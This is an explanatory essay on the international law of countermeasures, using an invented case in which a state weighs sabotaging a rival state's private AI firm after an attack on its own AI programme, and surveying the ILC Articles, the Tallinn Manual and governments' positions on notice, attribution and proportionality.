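# Countermeasures in international law: may a state answer an attack on its AI programme by sabotaging the attacker's private AI firms?

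## What countermeasures are, and the case to be tested

A countermeasure is an act that would ordinarily breach a duty one state owes to another, but that international law excuses because the other state committed a breach first. Lawyers call the state that suffered the first breach the injured state, and the state that committed it the responsible state. The injured state may take countermeasures only to make the responsible state end a continuing breach (cessation) or make good the injury by restoring what was lost, paying compensation or acknowledging the wrong (reparation), not to punish it.

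The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafted the modern rules, gives a typical example in its commentary on *Countermeasures*. France refused to let the airline Pan Am switch to a different size of aircraft in London on flights from the American west coast. The United States regarded the refusal as a breach of the two countries' air services agreement and responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. In 1978 an arbitral tribunal upheld the response. The suspension harmed the French carriers rather more than the refusal had harmed Pan Am, but the tribunal did not find it clearly disproportionate, partly because a principle of American air policy was at stake.

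Most countermeasures look like that one: a state withholds a landing right, a trade concession or a payment. But an injured state need not answer in kind. The Commission considered requiring this and rejected it, because the injured state may not owe an equivalent duty that it could suspend, and because no state should suspend certain duties, such as those that protect human rights. A state may therefore answer a cyber operation by freezing assets, or answer a treaty breach with a cyber operation. A response in the same field as the original breach tends to pass the legal tests more easily.

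### Why enforcement falls to the states themselves

States mostly lack the courts and officials that can enforce a contract between two neighbours. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, points out that there is no global police force. The UN Security Council can order measures to maintain or restore international peace and security. Beyond that, each state has to respond to violations of its own rights, and an international court with power over the dispute may not be available immediately, or at all.

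Dias uses Costa Rica to illustrate the problem. Between April and June 2022, ransomware, software that locks up data until the victim pays, crippled the country's customs controls, part of its government payroll and its social security fund. Exporters lost millions of dollars, teachers went unpaid and doctors could not open patients' records. Two criminal groups based in Russia demanded $25 million. Costa Rica refused, declared a national emergency and sought technical help from Microsoft, the United States, Israel and Spain. It could also have taken countermeasures if a state stood behind the attack or had unlawfully failed to stop it, but no public finding settled whether either was true. If so, Costa Rica might have frozen that state's assets, withheld money it owed that state, or tried to disable the computers from which the attack came.

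The Commission concedes in *Countermeasures* that states can abuse this kind of self-help, and that strong states have more scope to do so than weak ones. History gives some grounds for the worry, because countermeasures descend from reprisals, which for a long time included armed action. *The Law Applicable to Countermeasures against Low-Intensity Cyber Operations* (Tsagourias, 2015) traces them back to the Naulilaa arbitration of 1928, which arose after Portuguese soldiers killed and wounded German officers and German forces attacked Portuguese posts in Angola. The tribunal defined a reprisal as self-help by an injured state in response to an unlawful act, after an unsatisfied demand. Much of that definition survives, but courts and the Commission later removed armed force from it, and from the late 1970s "countermeasures" caught on as the name for the peaceful measures that remained.

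### Custom, and the Articles on State Responsibility

The right to take countermeasures comes from customary international law, which is unwritten. A rule of custom forms when states generally behave in a certain way and accept that the law entitles or obliges them to do so. Executive orders, diplomatic protests and official statements can all count as state practice. Lawyers look for evidence of acceptance in sources such as government legal opinions and national court decisions. States need not sign anything for a customary rule to bind them, but without an agreed text, people can disagree for decades about whether a rule exists and what it requires. Covert operations leave little evidence either way because states seldom explain them in public.

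The closest thing to a written code is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission completed in 2001. The UN General Assembly set up the Commission, a body of 34 experts, to recommend ways of codifying and developing international law. The Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) contains the text, 59 articles in four parts. The Articles contain what Tsagourias calls secondary rules, which govern what follows once a state has broken a primary rule. Primary rules set out what states must not do, and they come from treaties and the rest of custom. The Articles therefore don't settle whether one state may copy another's files, but they cover much of what the victim may do if the copying was unlawful.

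Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributed to it, meaning conduct that legally counts as its own, breaches a duty that binds it. The conduct of a state organ is always attributed to the state (Article 4), even when the organ exceeds its authority (Article 7). The conduct of private people or companies generally is not, but it is if they act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control in carrying out that conduct (Article 8). A state that has committed a wrongful act must stop it, if it is continuing, and make full reparation (Articles 30 and 31). If it does neither, Article 22 allows countermeasures.

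Article 22 excuses the injured state's act only towards the responsible state, and only temporarily. If the same act also breaches a duty to a third country, the injured state remains liable to that country. The suspended duty continues to exist, and the injured state must perform it again once the justification for the countermeasure ends. Article 27 also leaves open whether a state that relies on such an excuse should pay for material losses it has caused.

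The Articles have never become a treaty, but courts and tribunals often refer to them. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2023) collects 453 instances, up to January 2022, in which courts and tribunals referred to the Articles, their earlier drafts or the commentaries. Governments debated again in October and November 2025 whether to turn the Articles into a treaty, as the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* recounts. Some wanted a convention because it would bring certainty and let states participate equally in making the rules. Others feared that negotiators would undo agreement on points that most states already accept. The General Assembly's legal committee put the question off until 2028, and the full Assembly adopted the resolution on 15 December 2025, according to the United Nations'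 *Resolutions and decisions adopted by the General Assembly*.

In that debate Thornton (2025), speaking for the United States in *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee*, said that certain articles "go beyond existing customary international law", without specifying which. The United Kingdom made a similar but milder point the same day in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025), saying that the Commission had both codified existing custom and proposed ways to develop it, and that states still disagree about how far the articles reflect custom. Both delegations nonetheless described the text as a guide on which states rely.

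There is little dispute that an injured state may take countermeasures. As Dias reports in the Chatham House paper, states have disagreed since the drafting about how far the conditions on that right bind every state. A government can therefore argue that a condition it finds inconvenient never became law. This is hard to argue about proportionality, which the United States itself accepted during the drafting, but much easier to argue about some of the procedural steps.

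### Retorsion, self-defence and necessity

Three other grounds for action look similar and follow different rules.

Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaches no legal duty and so needs no excuse. A state may expel diplomats, withdraw voluntary aid or impose an embargo that no treaty forbids, whether or not the other state has done anything unlawful.

A state that suffers an armed attack may use armed force in self-defence, within the limits of the UN Charter. It may take countermeasures in response to a breach of any gravity, but these may not involve force.

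A state may plead necessity even if no one has committed an earlier wrong. The plea is available when breaching a duty is the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and the breach does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states owed the duty or of the international community as a whole. The International Law Commission (2007) rules out the plea if another lawful course is open, even one that costs more.

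A government that wants to hurt a rival's technology sector can often do so lawfully, through its own rules on exports, investment or visas. Such measures are retorsion, and they need not meet any of the conditions below. The government needs the law of countermeasures only when it wants to do something it has a duty not to do.

### The conditions

Articles 49 to 53 set out the conditions for countermeasures. A peremptory norm, mentioned in the table, is a rule so fundamental that states cannot set it aside even by agreement. Examples are the prohibitions of genocide, slavery and torture.

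| Article | What the injured state must do |
|---|---|
| 49(1) | Act only against the responsible state, and only to induce it to cease its wrongful act and make reparation |
| 49(2) | Confine itself to suspending, for the time being, duties that it owes to the responsible state |
| 49(3) | As far as possible, act in a way that allows it to resume those duties |
| 50(1) | Refrain from the threat or use of force, and respect fundamental human rights, humanitarian bans on reprisals and other peremptory norms |
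| 50(2) | Keep to any dispute settlement procedure that applies between the two states, and respect the inviolability of diplomatic and consular agents, premises, archives and documents |
| 51 | Keep the measure commensurate with the injury suffered, taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights in question |
| 52(1) | First call on the responsible state to meet its obligations, notify it of the decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate |
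| 52(2) | By way of exception to the notice and the offer, take such urgent countermeasures as it needs to preserve its rights |
| 52(3)–(4) | Hold off, or suspend measures already under way, if the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both states, unless the responsible state fails to carry out that procedure in good faith |
| 53 | Stop as soon as the responsible state has met its obligations of cessation and reparation |

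### The invented case

The following case is invented. Its two states, A and B, are not at war with each other.

State A runs an AI programme on its own territory. State B's intelligence service attacks the programme in one of three ways:

1. It copies model weights, the numbers learned in training that make an AI model work. A still has its model, but B can now run it too.
2. It corrupts a training run, the long computation that produces the weights. A loses $400 million and three months. There is no physical damage.
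3. It physically wrecks servers.

An intelligence service is an organ of its state, so whatever B's service does in that capacity counts as B's own conduct. A may still have difficulty showing that the service was behind the attack.

A wants to respond, and its attention falls on Firm F, a privately owned AI developer in B. It considers three replies:

- (i) a temporary, reversible interruption of F's computing;
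- (ii) the deletion or corruption of F's models;
- (iii) the physical destruction of F's data centre.

Sabotage here means deliberately damaging or disrupting an AI project. All three replies fit that definition, as do the corruption of A's training run and the wrecking of A's servers. Copying weights is closer to theft, since it leaves A's programme working as before. It is a useful test because A loses its advantage over a rival, and a court would find that loss much harder to measure than a bill for $400 million.

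In the main version of the case, F had no part in the attack. In a second version, F helped on B's instructions. Under Article 8, F's part in the attack then counts as B's conduct, but that alone does not make the rest of F's business B's conduct.

Three attacks, three replies and two versions make eighteen combinations, and one answer is unlikely to cover them all. A has a respectable argument if B's agents wreck A's servers with F's help and A interrupts F's computing for a day, but a very poor one if B copies some weights and A destroys the data centre of a firm that knew nothing about it. The combinations in between are harder, especially the one where B corrupts a training run and A responds by deleting the models of an uninvolved firm.

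The case is awkward throughout because A would suspend duties it owes to B, while the loss would fall on F. Countermeasures often hurt private companies, and the Commission accepts in *Countermeasures* that a firm may go bankrupt when an injured state suspends a trade agreement. In that example, though, the injured state aims its measure at the firm's government, whereas A would aim at F itself.

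### Three positions

Lawyers and governments approach operations like these from three positions.

On the strict reading, the conditions in the table apply in full to cyber operations, as they do to the suspension of an air services agreement. Before interfering with F's computers, A would have to demand that B stop and make reparation, give B notice and offer to negotiate, unless the urgency exception applied. Supporters of this reading argue that cyber countermeasures could otherwise lead to confrontation.

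The adapted reading starts from the same conditions but applies them more flexibly, because cyber operations move fast and depend on secrecy. Warning B, for example, may give it time to protect the systems that A plans to target. The main text for this reading is the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding study in which legal experts set out how international law applies to cyber operations. The current edition, Tallinn Manual 2.0, dates from 2017. Several governments have also asked for more latitude.

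The third position is that much cyber sabotage breaches none of the relevant primary rules. Tsagourias names three that a low-intensity cyber operation may breach: the duties not to use force, not to intervene in another state's affairs, and to respect its sovereignty. If B broke no rule when it corrupted the training run, A has no right to take countermeasures. But by the same reasoning, A might interrupt F's computing without having to justify it as a countermeasure.

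The positions disagree about how certain A must be that B was responsible, and whether acting against F can still serve cessation or reparation once the attack has ended. They also disagree about whether a private firm may be the target, when sabotage becomes a use of force, and how much damage to F would be proportionate to A's injury. Because most of this law is customary, the answer also depends a good deal on what states say and do, including whether they accept that A's allies may help.

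## The strict reading: the full conditions apply to cyber operations

A state that takes countermeasures decides for itself that another state has broken the law, then chooses and carries out the response, often before any court has looked at the facts. If it is wrong, it has itself broken the law, even if it acted in good faith, and the state it targeted may take countermeasures in return. Chen, Coco and colleagues (2024) accept both points in *Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, a report by two Chinese and two European experts.

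Suppose a third state attacked A's programme and left traces pointing to B. If A then interfered with Firm F, B would regard that as the first unlawful act in the dispute and might respond. Each government could believe it was enforcing the law. Schmitt and Watts (2021), writing about countermeasures by groups of states, attribute the law's strict limits to this risk of escalating retaliation and to the potential for abuse.

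Strong states have the most room to abuse countermeasures, particularly in cyberspace, where operations need skills that many governments don't have. Costa Rica needed foreign help just to recover from the 2022 ransomware attacks. The Chatham House paper concludes that many states, especially in the Global South, lack both the technical capacity to take cyber countermeasures and the legal knowledge to argue about them. A rule that lets injured states hack back freely would in practice benefit few countries.

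On the strict reading, the conditions make such a right tolerable. A demand gives the accused state a chance to put things right, and notice gives it a chance to say that the accuser has the wrong culprit. Chen and colleagues think notice is especially useful in cyberspace, because operations there are hard to trace and the two governments may need to clarify the facts. If A has made a mistake, a reversible measure does less lasting harm. The speed and secrecy of cyber operations, which others cite as reasons to relax the conditions, also make mistakes more likely.

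Some argue that countermeasures can reduce the risk of an arms race in cyberspace rather than feed escalation, as Dias notes. If they are right, the case for strict conditions has to rest more on inequality and on the danger of hitting the wrong state.

### How the Commission reached its compromise

The International Law Commission took up state responsibility in 1949, but governments argued most about countermeasures between 1992 and 2001, largely in comments on successive drafts in the General Assembly's legal committee. In 1992 Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, the special rapporteur then preparing the drafts, concluded from a survey of past incidents that customary law already required a state to make a demand before taking countermeasures. Other conditions had less support. That year, Bahrain said that the Commission's members disagreed about several of them.

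Some developing countries did not want countermeasures in the text. They called countermeasures "archaic" and said that allowing them favoured powerful states at the expense of "small and weak States". As Dias reads the record, these countries mostly objected on policy grounds. They thought the right to take countermeasures was harmful, but few denied that it existed. Uruguay denied it in 1995, and Brazil had done so in 1979 but had changed its view by 1992.

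Most governments that commented accepted that customary law already allowed countermeasures. Leaving them out of the Articles would therefore not have abolished them, and would have left weaker states without a written list of limits to cite. Chen and colleagues recount that China took a middle position in 2001, accepting countermeasures on condition that "appropriate restrictions" balanced their legitimacy against the need to prevent abuse.

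Other governments thought the restrictions went too far. The United States said that, apart from necessity and proportionality, the conditions were "far from clear" and had no basis in customary law. Singapore wanted some of them removed. Comments from Ireland and the Czech Republic suggested that at least some of the procedural steps were new law.

The duty to give notice and offer negotiations drew the most persistent opposition. Its critics included Germany, Ireland, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They and others argued that a state sometimes has to act quickly and in secret. Some also objected that a compulsory offer to negotiate would restrict a state's freedom to choose how it settles a dispute. An earlier draft had tried to meet the first concern with a separate category, "interim measures of protection", for urgent steps taken before notice. Several governments disliked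 the distinction, and the Commission replaced it with the exception for urgent countermeasures now in Article 52(2).

The Commission settled other disputes by leaving the text vague. Article 50 protects "fundamental human rights", but it never specified which rights those are, although Ireland, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had raised the question. James Crawford, the last special rapporteur, proposed in 2000 that some states other than the injured one should be able to take countermeasures. Many governments objected, and the final text leaves the point open. Crawford later wrote that countermeasures still carried "a history of power politics and gunboat diplomacy".

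The best argument for the strict reading comes from this history. Critics of countermeasures accepted a text that recognised the right to take them because the same text limited that right, so a government that relies on the right but rejects the limits is accepting only part of the compromise.

A weakness of this argument is that no state signed the compromise, so a strict reader has to show that each condition has become customary law. That is much harder to show for the notice requirement than for the ban on force.

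### Are the existing rules flexible enough?

Dias accepts that cyber operations often call for a fast, direct and secret reply, but denies that this calls for different law. States have not produced enough practice, or enough evidence that they regard such practice as lawful, to create special rules for cyberspace. Nor do they need special rules, in Dias's view, because the general ones already leave enough room:

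- **Speed.** A prior demand needs no particular form, and the injured state may act immediately after making it.
- **Secrecy.** In urgent cases the injured state may skip the notice and the offer to negotiate. Dias would also let it give notice afterwards in cases that are not urgent, if a warning would defeat the purpose of the measure and the two states could still settle the dispute peacefully.
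- **Repeated attacks.** The law does not allow countermeasures against a wrong that has not yet happened. But a wave of small, connected attacks, such as those that flood a website with traffic until it fails, may count as one continuing breach. The injured state could then act before the next wave arrives.
- **Lasting effects.** The injured state must choose a reversible measure if an effective one is available. It need not find the most reversible measure of all, and if it has no reversible option, it may still act.

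Dias is less accommodating on attribution and proportionality. Finland has suggested that a state may be able to identify the attacker only after an operation is over, when the best moment for countermeasures has passed. Dias replies that the injured state must still attribute the attack before it responds. Dias also asks for more caution than usual in judging proportionality, because malicious software can spread well beyond its target.

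The second point in the list stretches the idea of "existing rules". Article 52(2) makes an exception only for urgent countermeasures. Dias can go further only by arguing that the duty of prior notice never fully became part of customary law. Dias points out that the Air Services tribunal asked for a genuine effort to resolve the dispute alongside the countermeasures, and did not say that the effort had to come first. This view is reasonable but more lenient than the conditions in the table.

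Przemysław Roguski, who teaches public international law at the Jagiellonian University in Poland, takes a stricter view of procedure. Dias cites his paper in the Oxford Process (2022) compendium for the position that customary law requires a prior demand and that this duty applies as strictly in cyberspace as elsewhere. The Czech government took a similar position in 2024, requiring the demand but allowing urgent countermeasures without notice.

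The Chinese experts among Chen and colleagues are stricter still. They draw an analogy with electronic signatures, which the law treats as equal to handwritten ones only if they do the same job of identifying the signer and showing what the signer intended. Similarly, they argue, states may take countermeasures in cyberspace only if the restrictions work as well there as they do offline. If governments waive prior notice in urgent cases, they should tighten another restriction to compensate. These experts want the injured state always to try to settle the dispute first, even in an emergency, if only by asking to negotiate.

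They would also require it to tell the responsible state about an urgent countermeasure at the time or promptly afterwards. A countermeasure is supposed to persuade a government to change its conduct, and a government that doesn't notice the measure has no reason to change. This is a serious problem for covert sabotage, because if F's computers merely seemed to malfunction, B would feel no pressure to compensate A.

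### Governments that objected altogether

Everyone discussed so far accepts that an injured state may take countermeasures in cyberspace if it meets the right conditions. In 2017 China and Cuba objected to the idea itself at the UN Group of Governmental Experts, where experts from a limited number of countries were discussing how international law applies to information technology.

China strongly opposed the group's report on introducing cyber countermeasures. According to Chen and colleagues, it feared that states would abuse them and that militarising cyberspace would escalate conflicts between states. This was a change of emphasis from 2001.

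China's position has since softened, and it now has a use for the doctrine. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law lets the authorities freeze foreign-owned property and forbid dealings with foreign companies. These steps may conflict with China's trade and investment treaties, and the law of countermeasures could excuse them. Chen and colleagues wrote that, as of 2024, China no longer strongly opposed countermeasures in cyberspace. It mostly kept silent on whether they were allowed and welcomed discussion of how to restrict them.

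Cuba made its objection in a declaration at the group's final session in 2017. Dias counts Cuba among the states that have opposed cyber countermeasures on both legal and political grounds. Cuba had already spoken against countermeasures in 1992, during the drafting of the Articles, and in 2000 it treated them as a last resort.

Brazil explained its doubts more fully in the UN General Assembly's *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021), in a statement that the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online reference work, reprints under *Countermeasures*. Brazil questioned whether there was enough state practice and agreement to make countermeasures part of customary international law, and said that the Commission's articles on them contained a good deal of new law. It also recalled that several states had thought countermeasures "prone to abuses, especially due to the material inequality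 of states".

Brazil then gave three reasons for particular caution in cyberspace. States differ in their ability to trace attacks and to check accusations made by others. Attackers can disguise themselves, so a response may hit an innocent party. And events move so fast that a cyber dispute could escalate into physical conflict. The point about checking accusations goes beyond the usual complaint about inequality, because a weak state may be unable to show that it did nothing wrong.

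Brazil asked for more discussion of whether countermeasures are lawful, with any use of force ruled out from the start and priority given to peaceful settlement. It did not call them unlawful, but this was still a retreat from the acceptance that Dias finds in Brazil's statements of 1992, 1996 and 2000.

Brazil and the United States both say that the Commission went beyond custom. The United States treats the right to take countermeasures as settled and doubts some of the conditions, while Brazil doubts the right as well. If Brazil is correct, A cannot rely on countermeasures, however carefully it proceeds. Most governments that have published a view on cyber operations disagree with Brazil about the right.

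### What the strict reading means for A

Suppose B has corrupted the training run and the attack is over. A must have correctly identified B as the attacker, because an honest mistake would not excuse it. It must demand compensation from B, announce that it will take countermeasures and offer to negotiate, since a finished attack doesn't seem urgent. If B refuses to pay, A may consider interrupting F's computing. It could hardly justify deleting F's models while an effective and reversible interruption was available, and destroying the data centre would also run into the ban on force. A would also have to let B know why F's computers had stopped, and explain how a measure aimed at F counts as one against B, which is very difficult if F had no part in the attack. If B's agents were still copying A's weights, A could act at once without giving notice or offering to negotiate, though it would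 still have to make its demand.

### Do strict rules protect the first attacker?

Critics object that B attacked without warning, but A has to announce its response and then wait. In the meantime B can strengthen its defences, move its data and perhaps work out how A intends to get in. For this reason, Israel denied in a 2020 statement, reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, that states have an absolute duty to give advance notice of a cyber countermeasure. It suggested that notice is more practical in a field like trade, where it gives the other state a chance to reconsider without frustrating the response.

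One reply is that the rules require less than the objection implies. A does not have to say which countermeasure it has chosen, so B need not learn that F is the target. Once A has offered to negotiate, it may act while talks continue. It can repair and defend its own systems at any time, and it can still use retorsion, such as lawful limits on exports. Secrecy also matters outside cyber operations. A government that hears of a coming asset freeze can move its money, which is partly why the exception for urgent cases exists.

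Calling B "the first attacker" also assumes that A has identified the right state. The conditions protect a guilty B to some extent, but they protect an innocent B equally, and A may not know which it is facing when it decides how to respond.

This answers only part of the objection. An attacker that finishes quickly and then denies everything still gains from strict procedure, because A can no longer plead urgency and has to offer talks to a government that says there is nothing to talk about. A may still take countermeasures to obtain compensation, but B will have had time to prepare. If the interruption depends on a single undiscovered flaw in F's software, even a few days' warning could make it impossible.

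## The adapted reading: the Tallinn Manual and the states that want more room

Lawyers who favour the adapted reading would relax the procedural conditions to deal with that last problem. But their main text, the Tallinn Manual, follows the Articles on State Responsibility closely on most points.

### Who wrote the Manual, and how

In 2007 a wave of hostile cyber operations, mostly from Russian territory, hit Estonia. A year later cyber operations accompanied the war between Russia and Georgia. Schmitt and Pakkam recall in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (2024) that government lawyers had no ready answer on how international law applied. In 2009 the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn, Estonia's capital, launched a project to find one. The first edition of the resulting Tallinn Manual (2013) dealt mainly with armed conflict and the use of force, but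 had one rule on countermeasures. The second (2017) added much more peacetime law and covered countermeasures in greater detail.

Nineteen experts wrote the second edition under the direction of Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College. They had to agree unanimously on each rule, according to Jensen, a member of the expert groups for both editions, in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017). Beneath each rule they wrote a commentary that defines its terms, gives examples and shows where they disagreed. The commentary's wording indicates how many experts held a view. "Some of the experts" usually means several people or a small minority, and "a few" means one or two. If the experts "acknowledged a view", they thought it legitimate but none of them held it.

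Some of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought that a state must try cyber retorsion before cyber countermeasures if retorsion would probably work. On that minority view, A would have to consider blocking B's traffic on A's own networks before interfering with F's computers.

The Manual binds no one, because only states can make international law. Its introduction describes the text as the experts' opinion of the law as it stood in June 2016, not as a guide to best practice or a proposal for new rules. The CCDCOE, which sponsored the Manual, states on its *Tallinn Manual* page that the book represents only its authors' views, not those of NATO, the centre or any state. Since the experts set out to describe existing law, any passage that goes beyond what states had accepted by 2016 fails by their own standard, even if it is sensible.

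### Rules 20 to 25

Six rules deal with countermeasures.

| Rule | Content |
|---|---|
| 20 | An injured state may take countermeasures when another state breaches a duty it owes to the injured state. It may answer a cyber breach by other means, or another kind of breach by cyber means. |
| 21 | Countermeasures may serve only to make the responsible state comply with its duties. The commentary also covers reversibility and notice. |
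| 22 | Countermeasures may not affect fundamental human rights, amount to forbidden wartime reprisals or violate a peremptory norm. The state taking them must respect diplomatic and consular inviolability. |
| 23 | Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury. |
| 24 | Only an injured state may take countermeasures. Most of the experts thought that no other state could take them on its behalf, but this majority split over whether another state could help. |
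| 25 | A countermeasure may not breach a legal duty owed to a third state or other party. |

Most of this repeats the Commission's Articles. The clearest difference concerns notice. Article 52(2) excuses notice only in urgent cases, whereas the experts agreed, as Jensen reports, that a state need not give notice if doing so would make the countermeasure ineffective. The two tests often lead to the same result, but they can differ once the attack on the training run is over. A no longer urgently needs to prevent further damage, but a warning might lead F's engineers to find and repair the flaw that A planned to use, so under the experts' test A could act without notice.

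The experts also took a broad view of reversibility, and thought that a countermeasure could include deleting data even if this prevented some activity later. They disagreed on whether a state with two workable options must choose the more reversible one. A might cite their view on deleting data to defend deleting F's models. But deleting files that F can restore from a backup is very different from deleting the only copy of a model that took months to train.

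### The third edition

The centre is revising the Manual. Schmitt is again directing the project, according to the University of Reading, and shares the editing with Marko Milanovic, a law professor there. Milanovic's Just Security profile, *Marko Milanovic*, describes the work as ongoing. The Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Tallinn Workshops on International Law and Cyber Operations* (2023) gives the timetable presented at a workshop in Tallinn in February 2022. The organisers planned to consult governments in 2024 and 2025, finish the manuscript in 2026 and publish it in 2027. They intended to keep a similar structure and perhaps add trade, investment and environmental law.

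By June 2025, two lawyers at Oxford had contributed material on the peaceful settlement of disputes to the new edition of the Tallinn Manual, the university announced in *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025). The new edition should rest on firmer evidence than the last, because far more governments have now published their views. It will still be an academic work with no binding force.

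### Speed, secrecy and deterrence

Schmitt had made a general case for countermeasures before the second edition appeared, in *"Below the Threshold" Cyber Operations* (Schmitt, 2014). He observed that lawyers discussing hostile cyber operations concentrated on self-defence, although few if any operations had been serious enough to count as armed attacks. He thought this dangerous, because a government that believes it has no other effective response has an incentive to call a damaging operation an armed attack so that it can use force. Countermeasures are stronger than retorsion and less provocative than force. But the argument works only if states can use them in practice. If A had to follow a procedure that made any response useless, its leaders would again be tempted to exaggerate what B had done.

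Schmitt uses an attack on a country's banks to show how advance notice can defeat a response. The victim could reply by blocking electronic access to the attacking state's bank accounts. If the victim announced this first, the attacker could move its money abroad or fix the weakness that made the blocking possible.

A repair is the more lasting setback for the victim. A government that freezes assets can use the same legal power again, but once the target repairs the flaw a cyber tool depends on, the tool may stop working against other targets too. A could therefore lose more than one opportunity by giving advance notice.

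Deeks (2020), in *Defend Forward and Cyber Countermeasures*, takes the argument further. "Defend forward" is an American strategy, adopted in 2018, of disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source, even when that activity falls short of armed conflict. Deeks finds that most of the law of countermeasures, including the rules on attribution and proportionality, carries over to cyberspace without much difficulty. The duty to give notice in advance is harder to apply, and several governments had begun to loosen it:

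- **United Kingdom.** Jeremy Wright, then attorney general, denied that a state must always give notice before responding to a covert cyber intrusion. He said that the law should not force a state to expose highly sensitive capabilities.
- **France and the Netherlands.** Both accepted a general duty of notice but would waive it in urgent cases.
- **United States.** Paul Ney, the Defense Department's general counsel, noted in 2020 that states disagreed about whether secrecy or urgency could make notice unnecessary.

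Deeks concluded that these governments were shaping a special set of rules for cyber countermeasures, and that the exception to notice could become the norm. The evidence for this is uneven. France and the Netherlands asked for little more than Article 52(2) already allows, and Ney described a disagreement without settling it. Of these four, only Britain clearly claimed more room. Deeks also found no state that openly supported countermeasures against an attack that has not yet happened, and the Tallinn experts rejected them.

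The deterrence argument is that an attacker who expects a slow and ineffective reply has little reason to hold back. Deeks thinks countermeasures can discourage breaches by leaving the states that commit them worse off. But Schmitt points out that a state may not take countermeasures to deter, since their only lawful purpose is to restore compliance with the law. These positions are partly compatible, because A may hope that a lawful response to B will also discourage others. But it may not try to set an example by making the response harsher or by continuing it after B has stopped and made reparation.

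Secrecy also undermines deterrence, because an operation can't deter anyone if nobody recognises it as a response. Deeks suggests a way round this with a hypothetical example. Russian military intelligence plants malicious software in the voter rolls of twenty North Carolina counties in 2016 and prevents 20,000 people from voting. The United States expects worse in 2020, so it might temporarily disable a server that handles the Russian Foreign Ministry's communications, without warning Russia first. But an American official would already have said in a speech that the United States takes countermeasures against states that interfere with its elections. Shortly after the operation, the United States would tell Russia what it had done and why.

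This would let Russia understand what the pressure was for. But Deeks would also let the United States act without first telling Russia that it had broken the law, and even Article 52(2) does not excuse a state from making the prior demand.

### Speed and the problem of proof

The argument from speed assumes that the victim already knows who attacked it. Lahmann (2020), in *"Hacking Back" by States and the Uneasy Place of Necessity*, doubts that it often will. Attackers can fake digital traces, so reliable attribution requires a thorough investigation using several kinds of source, and the result generally improves with time. A state is therefore least likely to have adequate proof during an attack, when it has the strongest reason to respond quickly. If A needs six weeks to establish that B corrupted the training run, a few days' notice adds little delay. Secrecy is the better reason for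 relaxing the notice rule, because a warning can still spoil A's plan after a long investigation.

Lahmann expects governments that cannot identify the attacker in time to plead necessity instead, since that plea doesn't require any state to be at fault. Necessity is meant for rare emergencies, and Lahmann worries that routine use would make the law in cyberspace unpredictable. To be able to hack back, a government also usually has to keep software flaws secret when it could report them for repair. Criminals or hostile states may then discover and use the same flaws. If F runs its data centre on widely used software, A's own AI firms may use it too, and A's silence about a flaw could leave them exposed.

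Lahmann proposes a treaty that sets out a special emergency regime for cyberspace. Deeks also favours special rules but expects governments to develop them through what they say and do. Lahmann's route is slower, but it would give states without offensive cyber forces a say in the rules before others use them.

### Does operational need change the law?

Some governments want a different rule because of operational need, but that need alone does not change customary law. Deeks conceded in 2020 that there was not yet enough practice or acceptance to turn the new approaches into customary law, and the Chatham House paper took much the same view of special cyber rules in 2024.

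Secrecy makes such a change harder, because nobody can cite an operation that A never admits as evidence that A thought it lawful, so governments that want a right to act in secret have to argue for that right openly.

Some states have done so in published national positions, which Schmitt and Pakkam treat as evidence of what states accept as law. The legal weight of these positions is uncertain, and a study that Scottish Legal News covers in *States urged to clarify legal weight of cyber positions* calls on governments to clarify it. A minister who says that notice is impractical may be stating a view of the law or only complaining about it.

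Supporters of the adapted reading have a stronger argument if they interpret the existing exception rather than claim a new one. Schmitt and Pakkam write that, until states agree on what a rule means, each has some latitude to interpret it in good faith and in keeping with its purpose. The word "urgent" leaves room for this. As Deeks notes, the Commission's own example of an urgent countermeasure is a temporary freeze that stops the responsible state from withdrawing its assets. The Commission was evidently concerned about warnings that would defeat the response, not only about worsening damage. A government could reasonably argue that a warning would also defeat its response if the operation relied on a flaw that F would repair within days. It would be much harder to interpret away the requirement to make a demand first.

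According to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, some of the government officials and other participants at the February 2022 workshop in Tallinn thought that giving notice might not suit cyberspace and could make countermeasures ineffective. But someone also asked how the target of a covert operation would know that it was a countermeasure.

### Does the Manual speak for a narrow group of states?

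Critics see the Manual as the work of a small group of mostly Western states and their lawyers. A NATO-affiliated centre sponsored it, and the first group of experts consisted mainly of Western specialists in the law of armed conflict. The governments that Deeks relies on are also Western. Only 37 states, fewer than one in five UN members, have published positions on international law in cyberspace, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, which Khotcholava (2026) wrote for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research.

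Jensen replies that the second group included members from Thailand, Japan, China and Belarus, and that each of them had to accept every rule. The Dutch government organised meetings at which more than fifty states, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, could comment on the draft. For the third edition, the CCDCOE has invited suggestions from experts around the world. Schmitt and Pakkam add that national positions tend to rely on the Manual, although Schmitt, as its director, is not a neutral judge of its influence.

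This is a good defence of the six rules, most of which restate the Commission's text, but a weaker one of the flexible approach to notice. A government does not endorse the result by attending a consultation, and the experts were free to ignore its comments. Experts also don't speak for their countries. The second group had a Chinese member, but the Chinese experts who wrote about cyber countermeasures in 2024 wanted stricter procedures. The other 150 or so UN members may agree with the Manual, but we can't infer that from their silence.

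### How much more could A do?

The adapted reading lets A surprise B, but A must still attribute the attack and keep its response proportionate. Under Deeks's model, A would announce in advance that it regards attacks on its AI programme as breaches that justify countermeasures. It would interrupt F's computing without warning, then tell B why and what would end the interruption. A careful government would also demand compensation from B before acting, without mentioning F.

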